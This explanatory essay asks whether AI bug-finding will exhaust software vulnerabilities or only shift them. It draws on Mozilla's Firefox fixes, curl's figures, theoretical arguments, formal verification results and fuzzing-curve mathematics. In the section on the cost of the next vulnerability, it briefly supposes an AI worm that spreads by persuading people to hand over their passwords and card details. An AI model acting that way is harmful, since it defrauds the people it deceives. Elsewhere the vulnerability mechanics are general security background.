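# Whether machine bug-finding will exhaust software vulnerabilities or only shift them

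## The dispute, and what "running out" would mean

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program or its design that lets someone break a system's security rules, for instance by reading another customer's records or running code on a stranger's computer. Until recently, human experts and conventional testing tools found nearly all vulnerabilities. In 2026, AI systems began finding them in far larger numbers, and people who work on software security disagree about what will happen next. Some expect AI to clear existing code of nearly all its vulnerabilities, while others expect new code, faulty repairs and unfamiliar kinds of flaws to keep producing more.

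In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that a single AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had found. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would soon be able to find them all, because people had designed the browser so that people could reason about it. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, went further, saying that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted by Ars Technica in *Mozilla*, 2026). A few weeks earlier wtarreau, a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, had made a more modest guess that people probably report bugs faster than programmers write them, so the flood of reports could be a long backlog being cleared. Another commenter, rgmoore (2026), agreed in *Significant raise of reports* and added that developers would have to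 examine new code just as closely before merging it.

In July, Anthropic employee Alex Gaynor argued the opposite in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*. He wrote that teams who repair vulnerabilities one at a time will be overwhelmed, and should change their code so that whole kinds of flaw become impossible. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool that much other software relies on, had already asked how anyone would know that bugs were running out. In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) examined curl's figures and concluded, "We are not close."

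### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is any defect in a program, whether or not it affects security. An online shop that rounds a total the wrong way has a bug, but no attacker gains from it. A bug becomes a vulnerability when someone can use it to break a security rule, and the difference between the two can be small. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes an example. A web page can tell a table cell to span a certain number of rows, and Firefox kept a row count in a 16-bit field, which can hold values up to 65,535. The browser capped large values, but zero means "span all the rows that remain", so a page with more than 65,535 rows could get past the cap and overflow the field. This would matter little in a program that only opens its owner's files, but a browser opens pages from strangers, and Mozilla treated the overflow as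 a security bug.

An exploit is a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities. Firefox runs each site's content in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process usually needs another vulnerability to escape it. Mozilla's engineers give a high severity rating to any bug with certain symptoms, such as the use of memory that the program has already released. They generally do not build an exploit to check, but assume that someone with enough patience could exploit the bug. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, describe the difference between vulnerabilities and exploits as one between hazard and risk. Faulty code in a web server is a hazard, and becomes a risk only if an attacker can get malicious data to it. A count of vulnerabilities therefore overstates the number of usable attacks, often by a lot.

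Attackers pay most for zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that Bruce Schneier attributes to the United States and Israel in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014), used four of them.

A CVE record is a public, numbered entry, nominally for one disclosed vulnerability. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library disclosed in 2014, has the number CVE-2014-0160. In practice, a record can cover many vulnerabilities. Mozilla bundles the bugs that its own staff find, and a single record, CVE-2026-6784, covers 154 of them. Some other browser makers create no records for flaws they find themselves.

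A vulnerability class is a kind of flaw with a common cause. In SQL injection, an old example, a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever the user typed, so a user can type a fragment of command language and the database will execute it. Gaynor once worked on a codebase in which every database query had this flaw. The team sent all the queries through one safe function and eliminated the class from that codebase in a week or two.

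### Three ways of searching

A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes and other faults. Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches code no earlier input had reached, then vary it further. They work best on code that reads files or messages, and less well on flaws that appear only after an unlikely sequence of events. Firefox's fuzzers, for example, missed the table bug for years.

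A static analyser searches source code for error patterns without running it. One rule, for example, might flag every database command that a program assembles from user text. The analyser can examine code that no test ever reaches, but it also flags correct code.

An AI agent reads the source code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, then writes and runs a test case to check it. Mozilla essentially tells the model that a particular piece of code contains a bug and instructs it to find and demonstrate that bug. Requiring a demonstration makes the method practical, because in Mozilla's earlier trials the models only read the code and produced too many false alarms.

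### The pool, and four things that can happen to it

The pool is the set of unfixed vulnerabilities in a codebase at a given time. Repairs drain it. New features refill it, as do repairs that introduce new vulnerabilities. Stenberg similarly compares the new tools to a better filter that puts no rubbish into the water.

Finding a vulnerability does not remove it from the pool. If the maintainer never reads the report, the flaw remains and one more person knows about it. Each version of the code also has its own pool, so a home router that nobody updates keeps the vulnerabilities it shipped with, regardless of changes to the current version.

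If reports about a program dwindle to almost nothing, the cause may be saturation, which means only that one search method finds almost nothing more in a given version of the code. Suppose the program has 1,000 vulnerabilities and a fuzzer can trigger 300 of them. Once programmers fix those 300, the fuzzer finds nothing more, but 700 remain for anyone who searches in a different way. Some of the Firefox flaws of 2026 were in code that people inside and outside Mozilla had already fuzzed extensively. Stenberg likewise expects future tools to find bugs in code that today's tools have already scanned. He also passes on a suggestion that AI findings will level off within a few years, as those from fuzzing did. That would not necessarily mean that no vulnerabilities remain.

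Exhaustion is a much stronger condition, in which so few vulnerabilities remain that finding the next one, by any available method, costs more than it is worth to an attacker. Some vulnerabilities can remain, and because the condition depends on prices, it can end without any change to the code. If the next vulnerability in a program would cost $2 million to find and earn an attacker $1 million, the program is exhausted, but it would no longer be if a new tool cut the cost to $100,000. According to Mozilla, before 2026 the industry regarded zero exploits as unrealistic and tried to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. That goal resembles exhaustion for all but the richest attackers.

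Class shift is a fall in one class of vulnerability together with a rise in the absolute number of others. Percentages can mislead here, because a class's share can grow when its count does not. Suppose a program has 80 memory errors and 20 missing permission checks, and its owners fix 70 of the memory errors. Missing permission checks rise from 20% of the total to 67%, but there are still 20 of them, so no class shift has occurred.

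The remaining possibility is that the pool settles at a steady level because new vulnerabilities keep arriving. Suppose that searchers find and fix a tenth of the pool every year and that programmers add 60 new vulnerabilities a year. A pool of 1,000 then loses 100 and gains 60 in the first year. It keeps shrinking, more and more slowly, toward 600, the level at which a tenth of the pool equals the 60 added. If the searchers improve and remove a fifth every year, the pool settles at 300. Better searching lowers the steady level, but the level stays above zero as long as programmers keep adding vulnerabilities.

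The level can't be seen from outside, but Stenberg proposes judging it by the age of each vulnerability when someone reports it, which anyone with the project's history can check. If the tools catch nearly everything, only recent mistakes remain, and the age should fall towards zero. In the example above, a flaw survives for about ten years on average when searchers remove a tenth of the pool each year, and about five when they remove a fifth. In April 2026, neither the age of curl's vulnerabilities nor the project's rate of bug fixing had begun to fall. Stenberg concedes that one project is weak evidence. Still, curl had not run out of vulnerabilities by the autumn. Its April release fixed eight, and *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced fixes for twenty-two in the release of 14 October.

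### Sparse or dense

The question predates the AI systems that revived it. In May 2014 the well-known security writer Schneier discussed whether the US National Security Agency should keep the vulnerabilities it finds for spying or report them so that vendors can fix them. Schneier argued that the answer depends on how many vulnerabilities there are. If they are sparse, each fix removes one that an adversary may already have or would soon find. If they are plentiful, the US and China will mostly find different ones, and fixing those the US finds barely hinders anyone else.

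Suppose an attacker holds one vulnerability, drawn at random from the pool, and the defender finds and fixes three, also at random. The defender has an even chance of fixing the attacker's vulnerability if the pool holds six, but for the same money that chance falls to one in two thousand if the pool holds six thousand.

Schneier thought that vulnerabilities were plentiful but still mostly favored fixing them, because some are easier to find than others and everyone tends to find those. Two researchers independently discovered Heartbleed within two days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for two years. But a survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cites a 2017 RAND Corporation estimate that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year, so Heartbleed looks more like an exception than the rule.

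Dan Geer, another veteran of the field, addressed the question in a keynote at the Black Hat security conference in August 2014, the text of which Kill Screen carries. Geer said that removing one vulnerability is a real improvement if there are six, but has no detectable value if there are six thousand. Geer proposed that the US government outbid every other buyer of vulnerabilities tenfold and publish all that it buys, which would wipe out its adversaries' stockpiles along with its own. This would work if vulnerabilities are sparse "or even merely numerous", but if they are dense, it would only burden software makers with endless repairs and taxpayers with the bill. Geer bet that they were scarce enough, but noted that machines had begun to write very large web applications that contained flaws, and could not say how that would affect the answer.

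AI search most directly changes the other half of the ratio, the number of vulnerabilities found. Schneier's pessimistic case assumed that defenders find a small fraction of what exists, which was reasonable when each find took an expert weeks. A tool that finds hundreds of vulnerabilities in one program for one release can noticeably reduce even a dense pool. Attackers can run similar tools over the same code, so the two sides should also find the same flaws more often, which makes each repair more useful. Schneier (2024), in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities*, imagined a future in which developers remove all the easily findable vulnerabilities before they ship a program, but mentioned theoretical results that rule out finding every one. Aitel and Geer restated the sparse-or-dense question in 2025 and added that it may no longer matter if AI tools neutralise entire classes of vulnerabilities.

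The dispute still matters. Some forecasters expect the current surge to end once the tools have searched through existing code, but Lbath and colleagues point out that this assumes vulnerabilities are sparse.

### What the records count

Nobody can directly count the vulnerabilities in software. The evidence consists of CVE records, vendors' lists of fixes, the logs of fuzzing projects, the ages of vulnerabilities whose faulty line someone has traced to its origin, and catalogues of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. All of these cover only vulnerabilities that somebody looked for, recognised and chose to record.

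The CVE list is the largest of these sources, but its recent growth is hard to interpret. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The rise could reflect more vulnerabilities left to find, better tools, more people searching, or changes in how a few large organisations report. Six issuers account for two thirds of the increase, which fits the last explanation. Few records name the tool that found the vulnerability, so the share due to AI is also uncertain.

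The ages of flaws are more informative, but few are known. Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code for most Linux kernel records but only 2 to 3% of the others. Among the flaws they could date, they saw no sign of exhaustion. Severe flaws at least ten years old surfaced several times more often in the second half of 2026 than in 2025. Older studies of this kind of data do not settle the question. In 2005, Eric Rescorla found no clear depletion in mature software. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had audited it for years.

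Even a perfect log of discoveries would not show how many vulnerabilities remain. In the worked example, the pool that settles at 600 and the pool that settles at 300 both yield exactly 60 findings a year, because in a steady state people find vulnerabilities only as fast as new ones are added.

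## Whether a program's vulnerabilities can run out in principle

Even without knowing how many vulnerabilities a program has, we might be able to tell whether they can run out. Two papers use the theory of computation to argue that the supply is unlimited, but neither shows this for a program that has stopped changing. A more important, practical obstacle to finding them all is that many security rules exist only in people's heads, and no tool can find a violation of a rule it has no way to learn.

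### The argument from the halting problem

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) concludes that there will always be more vulnerabilities in any given piece of software. The argument begins with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that, for an idealised computer with unlimited memory, no procedure can take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would run forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

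Spring then imagines a function that takes any program and labels each state it passes through as secure or insecure, where a state is the whole content of the program's memory at one moment. To label every state, the function would have to know whether the list of states ever ends. But that would reveal whether the program stops, so the function can't exist. Rice's theorem is broader. For any non-trivial question about what a program does, such as whether a stranger can make it reveal a password, no procedure can answer correctly for every program.

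Real computers have limited memory, so Spring adds an argument about size. The number of possible states for a program that can use 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 8.4 billion digits. Cryptographers consider a search hopeless when the number of possibilities has 78 digits. Mathematical proof can reduce many states to a single statement, but Spring calculates that even with one statement for every kilobyte of memory, the number of possible interactions between statements would have a million digits. A program connected to a network can also keep reading new input forever, which Spring treats as equivalent to having unlimited memory.

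The mathematics is right, but Spring's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs, as Spring accepts. For example, anyone who reads a program that prints "hello" and stops can see that it will never reveal a password. A checker can also get around the theorem by rejecting every program it can't prove safe, though it will also reject some safe ones. Compilers for memory-safe languages do this for memory errors.

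An auditor who can't examine every state of a program doesn't know whether any vulnerabilities remain, which is different from knowing that some do.

A different problem with the argument from size is that it counts states rather than mistakes. Heartbleed could make a server leak any of an astronomical number of possible memory contents, but it was a single mistake that one patch removed. Spring's own definition treats equivalent failures as a single vulnerability. By that definition, a program of ten thousand lines can contain only a limited number of independent mistakes, no matter how many states it can reach.

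Spring is more persuasive about input formats. Some, such as PDF and HTML, are so flexible that no program can decide in every case whether a file is valid. Even simpler formats cause trouble when they contain a length field, a number that tells the program how much data to expect. In the Heartbleed flaw, an attacker sent a short message with a false length, and the server filled the rest of its reply with whatever lay next to the message in memory. Spring expects every program that reads such formats to have undiscovered flaws, but the evidence shows only that the formats are hard to handle safely. It also suggests designing simpler formats, as Spring recommends.

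### A program that writes its own flaws

Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, built a program whose number of vulnerabilities has no upper limit. Their *Vulnerability Factory* is 622 lines of C. It starts with eleven functions, each with one textbook flaw, such as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. Each time the program runs, it writes, compiles and loads a new module with five more flaws. It uses a counter to vary the details between modules. The vulnerable buffer holds 23 bytes in module 7 and 58 in module 42, so an exploit for one needs changes before it works on the other.

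After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* vulnerabilities, or 511 after a hundred runs. With enough runs, the number exceeds any limit.

One objection is that a thousand copies of the same mistake are still one mistake. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos reply that CVE records are assigned by component as well as by cause. OpenSSL and the related library LibreSSL routinely receive separate records for the same faulty pattern. This is a good reason to count the copies as separate CVE records. But a maintainer who corrected the five templates inside the generator would make every future module safe, ending the supposedly infinite series.

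They also consider the objection that the program has only eleven vulnerabilities when it starts. They answer that vulnerabilities lie in what a program does when it runs, as well as in its source code, and that a program may use its own output as new code. That is true, but it means the *Vulnerability Factory* models a program that keeps gaining code, with five new vulnerabilities on each run. If the owner stops running it after a hundred runs, it has 511 vulnerabilities, and every repair brings that number closer to zero. The formula therefore does not apply to a codebase that has stopped growing.

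Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos claim that vulnerabilities across all software are infinite, but concede that it may be possible to find and patch every one in a particular well-engineered program. The claim about all software is correct but weak, because there is no end to the programs that someone could write. They present their result as settling whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, but Geer and Schneier asked that question about the software that people actually run.

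### Mozilla's case for a finite supply

Mozilla's statement that "the defects are finite" is almost trivially true for a fixed program, since a finite text can hold only a finite number of independent mistakes. Mozilla's more ambitious claim is that defenders will be able to find them all. It bases this on how people build browsers. Firefox, which Mozilla calls "complex, but not arbitrarily complex", consists of modules that interact in limited ways, so an engineer can check one without holding the whole browser in mind.

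Modular checking is a good answer to Spring's arithmetic. If every part of a program can affect every other part, the combinations to check multiply, but if each part's guarantees hold regardless of what the others do, the checks only add up. Spring's example has about 3.4 million blocks of one kilobyte, so a fully modular program of that size would need about 3.4 million checks, which a computer can do. Spring calls such methods a good engineering choice but objects that each one establishes a specific property, such as the absence of certain memory errors, and not security in general.

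Mozilla's evidence comes from its experience with the AI model, which found no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla also knew of no kind of bug that humans could find and the model couldn't. The table bug is consistent with this, since anyone could understand it from the width of one field and the special meaning of zero. But this evidence can't rule out flaws that both humans and the model would miss. The model was trained largely on human writing, so it is likely to share some human blind spots. Mozilla rejects the possibility that future models will find vulnerabilities beyond human comprehension, on the grounds that humans designed the code to be understood.

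That reason depends on humans continuing to understand the code. In a footnote, Mozilla warns that as AI does more of the development, codebases may outgrow human comprehension, and bugs could then become more complex at least as fast as the tools improve. It says developers have to keep code comprehensible, especially in browsers and operating systems. The prediction that defenders can find every defect therefore depends on how people write software from now on.

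### Rules that the code does not contain

Even a perfectly modular program can break a rule that nobody wrote down. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, gives the example of a medical records database. The organisation allows only doctors who are US citizens to read the records, but the program also admits nurse practitioners who are US citizens. Because the rule appears nowhere in the program, a tool that reads the code would find no error in a condition that admits both professions.

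Suppose two hospitals install identical copies of this program, and the second hospital does want its nurse practitioners to read the records. The first copy has a vulnerability and the second doesn't. Any tool that looks only at the code must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. More computing power doesn't help, because the code doesn't show who each hospital wants to have access. Spring makes a similar point about DNS servers, the machines that translate website names into network addresses. Some organisations run them for the whole internet and others only for their own staff, so a server that answers a stranger may be working properly or misconfigured.

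The number of vulnerabilities can therefore grow without any change to the code. If the second hospital tightens its rules next year, it acquires a vulnerability that day. Saxe points out that for some of these flaws, no rule exists until a person decides what it should be.

Nobody knows how much of the pool consists of such flaws. Many unwritten rules leave traces in a program's code, manuals or tests. If nine functions check a user's profession before opening a record and a tenth doesn't, a reader can guess that the tenth is a mistake. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) covers a wider group, logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules of how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for. The paper compares four ways of using language models to find them and reports that the simplest methods worked best.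 AI tools can therefore infer some unwritten rules, but they couldn't learn the hospital's rule about nurse practitioners unless someone told them.

### What a proof can exhaust

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must or must not do. A small, trusted program called a proof checker confirms every step of the proof. Unlike a fuzzer, which tries inputs one at a time, a proof can cover all of them at once, much as one can prove that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* without trying every pair of numbers.

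Until recently, this took too much labour for most software. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, contributors who set out to verify Rust's standard library worked almost entirely by hand for the first year. They wrote 725 harnesses, small programs that tell a verification tool what to check, and more than 50 proofs of another kind, which together covered only a small fraction of the library.

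In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published security proofs for libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. OSS-Fuzz already had test programs that feed generated inputs into each library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 of these libraries. Fuzzing checks only the inputs a program is given, but for 239 of the test programs, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.

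The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. Yet the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). So Spring's enormous numbers don't prevent this kind of result. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While building them, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

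For these entry points the result is stronger than saturation, because no fuzzer, human expert or future AI model will find an input under 64 megabytes that crashes the verified program, provided that the mathematical model matches the real machine. As EconoTimes explains, the guarantee applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a modelled version of Linux and a RISC-V processor, and it doesn't establish that the libraries have no other bugs. An encryption library that accepted an expired certificate could still satisfy the theorem, because accepting the certificate wouldn't make it crash.

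The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on x86. This was only one program, but it shows that the approach also works on x86.

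Other limits would remain on any processor, because every proof depends on assumptions about things outside it. Saxe illustrates this with a function that provably can't read secrets or change protected files if the data it receives is safe. A program then passes it data from a trusted website. If an attacker has taken over the website, the data isn't safe and the proof gives no protection, even though the theorem is still true.

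Formally verified systems have also had bugs in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. The bugs arose because the proofs relied on false assumptions about parts they did not cover. MIT's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, give examples of such parts: the operating system that sends the network packets, the way people run the verification tool, and the specification itself, which can guarantee too little or too much.

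*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes a 2026 test in which the blog's author fuzzed a version of the compression library zlib with Claude's help. The library's developers had verified this version in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. In 105 million runs, the fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs rely on, so it could affect other Lean programs too.

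Specifications can also be wrong. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) alleges that a formal specification used by Cryspen, a maker of verified encryption software, described a different function from the one in the official standard, FIPS 203. Code proven to match that specification would do the wrong thing. The two companies are in an open dispute, so this account is not neutral. Bhargavan (2026) gave Cryspen's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writing that the company had always explained to users what it verified and against which specifications, but was revising its documentation to make this clearer.

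In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of work, but the argument is sound. It also means that verification could help with part of Saxe's hospital problem. To get a proof about its records system, the hospital would first have to write down who may read what, and then even an ordinary test could reveal the mistake about nurse practitioners.

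### The cost of the next vulnerability

Even if a program has an endless supply of vulnerabilities, they can be exhausted in practice if the next one becomes too expensive to find. Spring leaves open whether defenders can raise the cost that far.

Spring does give a reason for doubt. If vulnerabilities become harder to find while demand stays the same, their price will rise until searching is profitable again. But buyers have alternatives, which limit how high the price can go. Attackers can study a security update to learn what it repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. They can also attack without using bugs at all. Saxe describes a hypothetical AI worm that spreads by persuading people to hand over their passwords and credit card details. If an exploit costs $3 million and tricking an employee costs $50,000, most criminals will choose the cheaper method.

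An intelligence agency that wants to read the messages of one very careful person may have no such alternative, and would still pay the $3 million. It also needs only one working exploit. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos similarly point out that if three or four products run on 90% of machines, one exploit for each is enough to put all those machines at risk. The best-funded attackers would therefore not run short until a popular program had almost no vulnerabilities left.

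## Why discovery slows: the mathematics of a discovery curve

Each new vulnerability takes more effort to find as a search goes on, and how fast that effort grows depends on how much a program's vulnerabilities differ in difficulty. The simplest case is a fixed pool, where nobody adds code or changes the search method. A short calculation then gives the whole discovery curve. It works for bugs of any kind, so it also applies to the many experiments that count crashes without checking which of them an attacker could use.

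### The chance of missing a bug again and again

Let one unit of effort be a fixed amount of searching, such as a million fuzzer inputs or an hour of an AI agent's time, and let *p* be the chance that one unit finds a particular bug. Each unit misses the bug with chance 1 − *p*, so if the units are independent, *n* of them all miss it with chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one finds it with chance 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A bug with *p* = 0.01 has a 37% chance of remaining undiscovered after 100 units and about a 1 in 23,000 chance after 1,000.

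Adding up these chances over all the bugs gives the expected number found after *n* units:

*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

Here *p*ᵢ is the chance for bug number *i*. The next unit is the first to find bug *i* only if all *n* earlier units missed it and this one doesn't, so the expected yield of the next unit is:

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

Every term in this second sum shrinks as *n* grows, so the expected yield falls. Easy bugs eventually contribute almost nothing because the search has almost certainly found them already, and very hard bugs contribute little because the next unit will almost certainly miss them. A bug contributes most when its chance of being found per unit is about 1/*n*, and then it adds only about 0.37/*n*. So if a program started with 400 bugs, the expected yield after 1,000 units is at most about 0.15 bugs per unit, whatever the mix of difficulties.

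Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* (2014), a data scientist's blog post, gives the same formula and lists the conditions it needs. The program, the fuzzer and the definition of a distinct bug must stay the same, no bug may be so easy that a tenth of all inputs trigger it, and earlier finds must not change the chances of later ones. AI agents in particular may break the last condition, since they can learn from what they find.

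### Four hundred bugs

Suppose a program has four groups of 100 bugs, and each group is ten times harder to find than the one before. The formula gives these expected results:

| Units of effort | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.0001 | *p* = 0.00001 | Total found | Units per further bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 74 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 63 | 10 | 1 | 174 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 10 | 273 | 218 |
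| 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 363 | 2,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 22 million |

Each tenfold increase in effort adds about 100 bugs until the search reaches the hardest group. On a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width, the first few totals lie almost on a straight line.

That line doesn't show where it will end. Suppose the program also had a fifth group of 100 bugs, each with a chance of one in a million. After 10,000 units the searcher would have found 274 bugs instead of 273, even though the program started with 500 instead of 400. A group that the method can't find at all, such as missing permission checks that never cause a crash, would have *p* = 0 and never affect the curve.

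Real curves can take a long time to flatten. The Microsoft post describes a 2008 study in which Jason Shirk, Lars Opstad and Dave Weinstein fuzzed more than 250 of the parsers in Windows Vista, the components that read files and other structured data. Most of the parsers that crashed at all did so within about 500,000 inputs. But when they ran one of the fuzzers for 27 million inputs, its curve still hadn't flattened.

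### A better method restarts the climb

After 100,000 units, the searcher in the table has found 363 bugs, 37 of the hardest group remain, and finding the next one will take about 2,700 units. A new method then raises the chance of finding each remaining bug a thousandfold, from 0.00001 to 0.01 per unit. With it, the searcher finds about 23 of the 37 in the next 100 units and practically all of them within 1,000. The old method would have needed another 100,000 units to find 23. Anyone who plotted the bug reports would see a flat line suddenly climb, and might conclude that the code had got worse when it hadn't changed.

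Microsoft Research argues that a bug's chance of discovery depends more on the fuzzer than on the product. A sophisticated fuzzer can run millions of inputs until it seems to have found everything, and the next day a new fuzzer written in five lines of Python can find many more good bugs. Microsoft Research therefore recommends using different fuzzers rather than running one for longer, and expects twelve different fuzzers running for a month to beat one running for a year.

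Results from AI agents depend on the method in the same way. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models twelve components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without source code or hints. Each model could produce up to three million tokens, the small pieces of text that models generate, on each component. Across all twelve, Grok 4.7 found 18 distinct bugs in the first million tokens, 6 in the second and 1 in the third, where 11 of its 12 reports were invalid or duplicates. From that curve alone, the components would seem to have few bugs left.

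On the same twelve components, GPT-6 Sol found 51 bugs in the first million tokens, 22 in the second and 43 in the third, a total of 116 against Grok's 25. For 77 of 110 findings of previously unknown bugs, another model had already inspected the same function by that point in its own budget but never reported a bug there, so looking in places the others never reached doesn't fully explain Sol's lead.

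Sol's rise from 22 to 43 doesn't fit the formula, in which the expected yield always falls. The agent may have become better at finding bugs as it learned how the components worked. The rise may also have been luck, if bugs tend to turn up together. According to Microsoft Research, the output of a fuzzer that learns from its finds still fits the formula if clusters of 3 to 15 bugs are counted instead of single bugs. Sol's bugs were concentrated, with 99 of the 116 in three components that read disk images. If they came in clusters of about ten, the second and third stages would differ by only about two clusters.

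### Why more machines buy so little

If the curve flattens, a searcher can try adding more computers. Böhme and Falk measured how much this helps in *Fuzzing* (2020), using a model from Böhme's *STADS* (2018). The model treats fuzzing like an ecologist's survey of insects. Each input is a catch, and each bug or newly reached piece of code is a species. Ecologists can estimate how many species they haven't yet seen, and Böhme applied their methods to software.

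The experiments took more than four years of processor time and covered almost 300 open-source programs. Böhme and Falk ran the fuzzer LibFuzzer for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, and repeated each run four times. They also ran it on 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with at least one known vulnerability, and repeated those runs 20 times. They ran another fuzzer, AFL, on six large programs for 96 hours, and in one case for 90 days.

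Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines in their main experiments rather than renting thousands of them. They recorded when each discovery occurred in the original run and divided those times by the number of machines, so a simulated run on 64 machines made each discovery in 1/64 of the time. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead, so the results are a best case.

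Each doubling of machines added roughly the same number of discoveries. In the Google suite, a straight line on a logarithmic axis explained more than 97% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities found. Those counts were small because the experiment recorded only the first crash in each of 25 programs. The counts of OSS-Fuzz runs that crashed and of code reached were larger, and they fitted a straight line just as well. Finding a steady number of new bugs therefore requires exponentially more machines.

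Finding the same bugs sooner is easy with more machines. One machine needed 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose a certain number of vulnerabilities in the Google suite, and 512 machines would need less than a minute. The second figure comes from dividing every time by 512, so it assumes a 512-fold speedup. Real machines do worse unless they share what they find. In a small test with 32 fuzzers running in parallel, those that did not share discoveries did little better than fuzzers that ignore which code they reach.

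Böhme and Falk illustrate the difference with a hypothetical case. Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new, so it switches to 2.5 million machines and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes them, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month. Böhme and Falk estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, would have about a 15% chance of finding one. That estimate looks too low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

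The four-group example shows where the straight line comes from. On a logarithmic axis, each bug's chance of discovery stays near zero until the effort approaches 1/*p*, then climbs to nearly one within a couple of tenfold increases. If the values of 1/*p* are spread evenly along that axis, each tenfold increase in effort reveals about the same number of new bugs, and the total rises in a straight line. Böhme and Falk simulated programs with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 bugs whose chances were spread over 32 doublings. With a single bug the curve was one steep rise, but with 1,000 it was almost straight.

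Individual programs don't always follow the line. Böhme and Falk point out that the law doesn't hold if every bug is equally hard to find or only one is left. For three of the six programs they tested with AFL, exponentially more machines produced less than a steady increase in useful new inputs. In the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In libxml2, which reads XML files, coverage rose unexpectedly, and the 90-day run showed two straight stretches instead of one, so extrapolating from the first would have missed the second.

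Böhme and Falk's mathematics covers only fuzzers whose chances never change, but LibFuzzer and AFL improve their chances by building on earlier inputs. The model therefore makes the straight line observed for those two plausible but doesn't prove it.

### Speed and skill

Several practitioners told Böhme and Falk that the answer was a better fuzzer, not more machines. Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed, and that better ways of varying inputs can cut the effort of finding it by orders of magnitude. In *Preprint survey*, a commentary on the study, Hamelin agrees that smarter fuzzers would find more, but expects them only to move the barrier, because once a smarter fuzzer has found what it can, the next bug again takes exponentially more effort to find.

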